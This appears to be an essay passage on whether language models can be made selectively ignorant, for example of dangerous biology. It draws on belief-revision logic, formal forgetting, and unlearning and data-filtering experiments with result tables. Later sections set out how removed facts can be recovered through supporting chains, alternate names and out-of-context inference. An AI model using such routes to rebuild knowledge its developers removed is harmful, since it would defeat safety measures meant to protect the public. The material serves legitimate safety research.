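Each speaker still needs what Putnam called a stereotype, a standard description of the typical case. Some stereotypes contain more knowledge than others. The one for *tiger* is enough to recognize most tigers, while the one for *molybdenum* may be only that it is a metal. Putnam used the word *molybdenum* without knowing whether anyone could make pans from the metal.

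Ordinary speakers are therefore good evidence that a person can command a language while being ignorant of a domain. But Putnam's theory explains what a speaker's words refer to, not how much the speaker can say with them. Someone who knows only that molybdenum is a metal can ask for a molybdenum pan but can't write a page about molybdenum. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were in much the same position with medicine, writing badly about it but normally about other things.

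Most people know more about viruses than Putnam knew about molybdenum, such as that flu spreads from person to person and that vaccines protect against some diseases. A model would need this common knowledge too to have an ordinary speaker's command of English, so developers who want such a model should remove only specialist knowledge.

### Giving up a belief

Ordinary speakers lack knowledge because they never learned it. Giving up a belief one already holds is harder, because other beliefs may imply it. Suppose someone believes that European swans are white and that a particular bird is a European swan, and so believes that the bird is white. To stop believing that the bird is white, they must give up at least one of the other two beliefs, and logic does not determine which.

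Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such changes in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains how it handles *contraction*, the removal of a belief *p* from a set of beliefs *K*. First, find every subset of *K* that does not imply *p* and that would imply it if it were any larger. These subsets are called remainders. Next, a selection function picks the best of them. The result is whatever the selected remainders have in common:

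K ÷ p = the intersection of the selected remainders

With only the three beliefs about the swan, there are two remainders, one containing "European swans are white" and the other containing "it is a European swan". Selecting either one preserves a belief, but selecting both preserves none because they have no belief in common.

Gärdenfors proposed giving up the belief with the least *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning the one least useful for explaining and deciding things. (This differs from the entrenchment of frequent phrases in usage-based linguistics.) A general law explains more than a single fact, so the person should keep the belief about European swans and give up the belief about this bird. By the same reasoning, a developer who wanted to make a dangerous fact impossible to derive should keep general biology and remove particular facts. That would preserve the most useful knowledge,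 but a law that supports many harmless inferences may also support dangerous ones.

AGM contraction also has a property called Recovery, which would be a serious weakness in a method for removing dangerous knowledge. If someone removes a belief and later adds it back, all their original beliefs return. In the swan example, the person must therefore keep the belief "if it is white, it is a European swan", which followed trivially from their original beliefs. If they later see that the bird is white, they must conclude that it is a European swan. A model that worked this way would regain other removed facts as soon as a user supplied one of them.

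Recovery is hard to avoid without causing other damage. An alternative called severe withdrawal avoids it, but implies that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. At least one of these beliefs would be impossible for her to give up without losing the other. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction operation for logically closed sets of beliefs that avoids Recovery.

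### Giving up a word

Logicians also study *forgetting*, which removes a word from a theory rather than a belief. Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, traces the usual method to George Boole in 1854. To forget a statement, write the theory once with the statement true and once with it false, and join the two versions with "or". Suppose the theory T says that rain makes the road wet and that a wet road is slippery:

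T = (rain → wet) and (wet → slippery)

T with "wet" true = slippery

T with "wet" false = not rain

T after forgetting "wet" = slippery or not rain = rain → slippery

If "wet" is true, the first half of T holds automatically and the second half requires the road to be slippery. If "wet" is false, the second half holds automatically and the first requires no rain. Combining the two cases with "or" gives "rain makes the road slippery", which doesn't mention wetness. Forgetting "rain" instead would leave only "a wet road is slippery".

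Delgrande defines forgetting more generally as keeping every consequence of a theory that the remaining vocabulary can express, so forgetting a word doesn't damage anything that can be said without it. Selective ignorance is therefore logically coherent, at least for theories that logic can represent. A holist could object that forgetting changes what the words *rain* and *slippery* mean, but the definition does not address meaning. On this point Delgrande contrasts forgetting with contraction, which concerns beliefs about the world and so can't avoid questions of interpretation.

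Forgetting also preserves information that a developer might want removed. The theory keeps the prediction that rain makes roads slippery but loses the explanation. If the forgotten word named an intermediate step in a dangerous procedure, the theory would still link the starting materials to the outcome.

The method becomes harder in first-order logic, which can describe individuals and the relations between them. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter extended forgetting to this logic in 1994. Forgetting a single fact about named individuals works much as before. To forget a whole relation, one replaces its name with "some relation or other", and first-order logic cannot always express the result.

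For example, suppose that every child of a Campbell is a Campbell, that Ann is a Campbell, and that Bob isn't. After forgetting "Campbell", we should still know that Bob is not Ann's child, grandchild, great-grandchild, and so on. First-order logic can express each of these statements using "child of", but it can't express all of them in a single sentence. Delgrande's definition allows an infinite set of sentences, so the result exists even though nobody could write it all down.

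### What happens in a model

AGM theory assumes a perfect reasoner who believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Language models fall far short of that. Hase and colleagues studied the editing of single facts in a model, which many papers treat as a form of belief revision. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on statements about an artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of study affected their likely occupation. They then changed one fact at a time and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner that had the same evidence.

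The edited model always produced the new fact. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation, the model answered correctly only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. A larger model might do better, since this one had not learned what *and*, *or* and *not* mean. Still, the result counts against the idea that removing one belief must disturb all the beliefs that depend on it.

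Damage from unlearning spreads in models, but it seems to depend more on how similar facts are than on how they are logically related. Sondej and Yang found that making a model unlearn the capital of France also made it largely unlearn the capital of Spain, although neither fact implies the other. A web of belief is therefore a poor description of how the damage spreads.

Hase and colleagues also point out that removing a fact does not determine what should replace it. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it is unclear where they would live. They question whether models have beliefs to revise. A model may be more like a database, or may express the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating. In either case, its developers could not expect it to restore consistency by itself.

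### The price of deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues measured what else must be removed before a fact can no longer be deduced. They trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove one family relationship at a time. Using 48 rules about families, they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every deduction of the target relationship. The facts that remain after removing such a set correspond to one of AGM's remainders, with the 48 rules in place of full logic. As with the swan, there is more than one way to choose what to remove, since more than half of the facts had 6 to 17 different minimal sets.

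*Recall* is the share of a minimal set that an unlearning method removed, measured on the set it came closest to removing entirely. *Accuracy* is the share of all other facts that the model kept. None of the four methods reached an average of 0.8 on both. At a recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With 700 facts in total, making one fact underivable meant losing about 160 unrelated ones. Gradient ascent did little damage when Wu and colleagues required the model to forget only the target itself.

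Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs, even though the score excludes the facts that had to be removed. This is further evidence that removing facts does more damage to knowledge that resembles them.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, reduced the collateral loss by choosing more carefully which supporting facts to remove. They worked with facts from the Harry Potter novels, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. For each of 100 target facts, they searched the model for chains of facts that imply it. They then chose a set to remove that would break every chain, keeping the model's total confidence in the removed facts as low as possible. Confidence here serves as a measure of entrenchment.

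Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a confidence of 0.9 in each of the two facts about who Ron's parents are, 0.7 in who Ginny's father is and 0.6 in who her mother is. One chain runs through the father, Arthur, and another through the mother, Molly. Removing both facts about Ginny's parents breaks both chains and removes a total confidence of 1.3, while removing both facts about Ron's parents removes 1.8. The procedure would therefore leave a model that can still name Ron's parents but not Ginny's.

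The table shows results for a version of NPO that also trains on retained text. The forgetting score measures how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact of each supporting chain has fallen. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong. "Nearby facts" is the share of unchanged answers about related facts.

| Model | What developers removed | Forgetting score | Nearby facts | MMLU | Reasoning test |
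|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all support found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.744 |

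On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting with little damage to nearby facts, but on Gemma it left much of the support in place. A high forgetting score can also be misleading, because a model that answers every question wrongly counts as having forgotten everything. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to remove all the support from Gemma, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.000, but the scores for nearby facts and reasoning fell to zero. Gemma's MMLU score fell only from 0.760 to 0.738, which is another reason not to rely on MMLU to detect damage.

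A cut also protects only against the chains that the search found. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets in Qwen from 100 to 200, the average forgetting score fell from 0.92 to 0.73, perhaps because the search missed more of the chains for the added targets. A removed fact can also be recovered in other ways. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of inference that can recover one, including using another name for the same person and ruling out every alternative.

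A model can have the supporting facts and still not use them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often contain two facts but fail to combine them. Sometimes a model retrieves the person or thing that connects the facts, but its later layers do not use it. The scores from Wu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues are based on which supporting facts remain, so they may overstate what a model can infer unaided. They are more relevant to a user who asks for the facts separately and does the reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounts for such a user by proposing a strong language model as the adversary in tests of unlearning.

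### Working out what the text leaves out

Filtering data before training has the same problem, since the remaining documents may contain hints about what the filter removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers tested whether a model could combine such hints. They trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and a place labeled "City 50337", which was Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single example gave the answer. After training, the model identified City 50337 as Paris and correctly answered questions about its country and typical food more often than a baseline that accounted for lucky guesses.

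The model did this without writing out any reasoning and without the examples in its prompt. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, still without written reasoning, it essentially failed. It must therefore have identified the city during training. In other tasks, models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips and the definition of a function from input-output pairs.

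These experiments made inference easier than it would be after filtering. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and it already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to match a new name to a familiar place. A model trained without virology would have to reconstruct knowledge it had never learned under any name. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about as well as guessing on WMDP-Bio, so any hints left in their training text did not help them much.

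Better models might do more with the same hints. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about invented chatbots in earlier training to work out which chatbot had produced certain examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. A filter that keeps one model ignorant may therefore fail with a stronger model trained on the same text.

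### What developers can achieve

The easiest aim is to stop a model from stating chosen facts. If the facts are few, developers can often do this with little damage to the model's other abilities. It also gives the least protection, because the supporting facts remain in the model and further training may bring the suppressed ones back.

Developers can train a model without any knowledge of a domain by leaving out its texts. They have to decide what to remove before an expensive training run, and the model loses some adjacent knowledge as well as the domain's vocabulary. It may also learn the missing facts from a document that a user supplies. These limits don't make selective ignorance incoherent, since ordinary speakers live with all of them.

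Developers can make only particular facts impossible to work out, and only by particular kinds of inference. If the retain domain implies a fact, no model can keep the whole domain and also lack the means to infer that fact. Demanding both is the only incoherent version of selective ignorance. Developers who want underivable facts must give up some of what they meant to keep, which for dangerous biology could include ordinary biology and chemistry. Those subjects share far more words with everyday English than advanced virology does, so making facts underivable is also the aim most likely to damage a model's general language competence.
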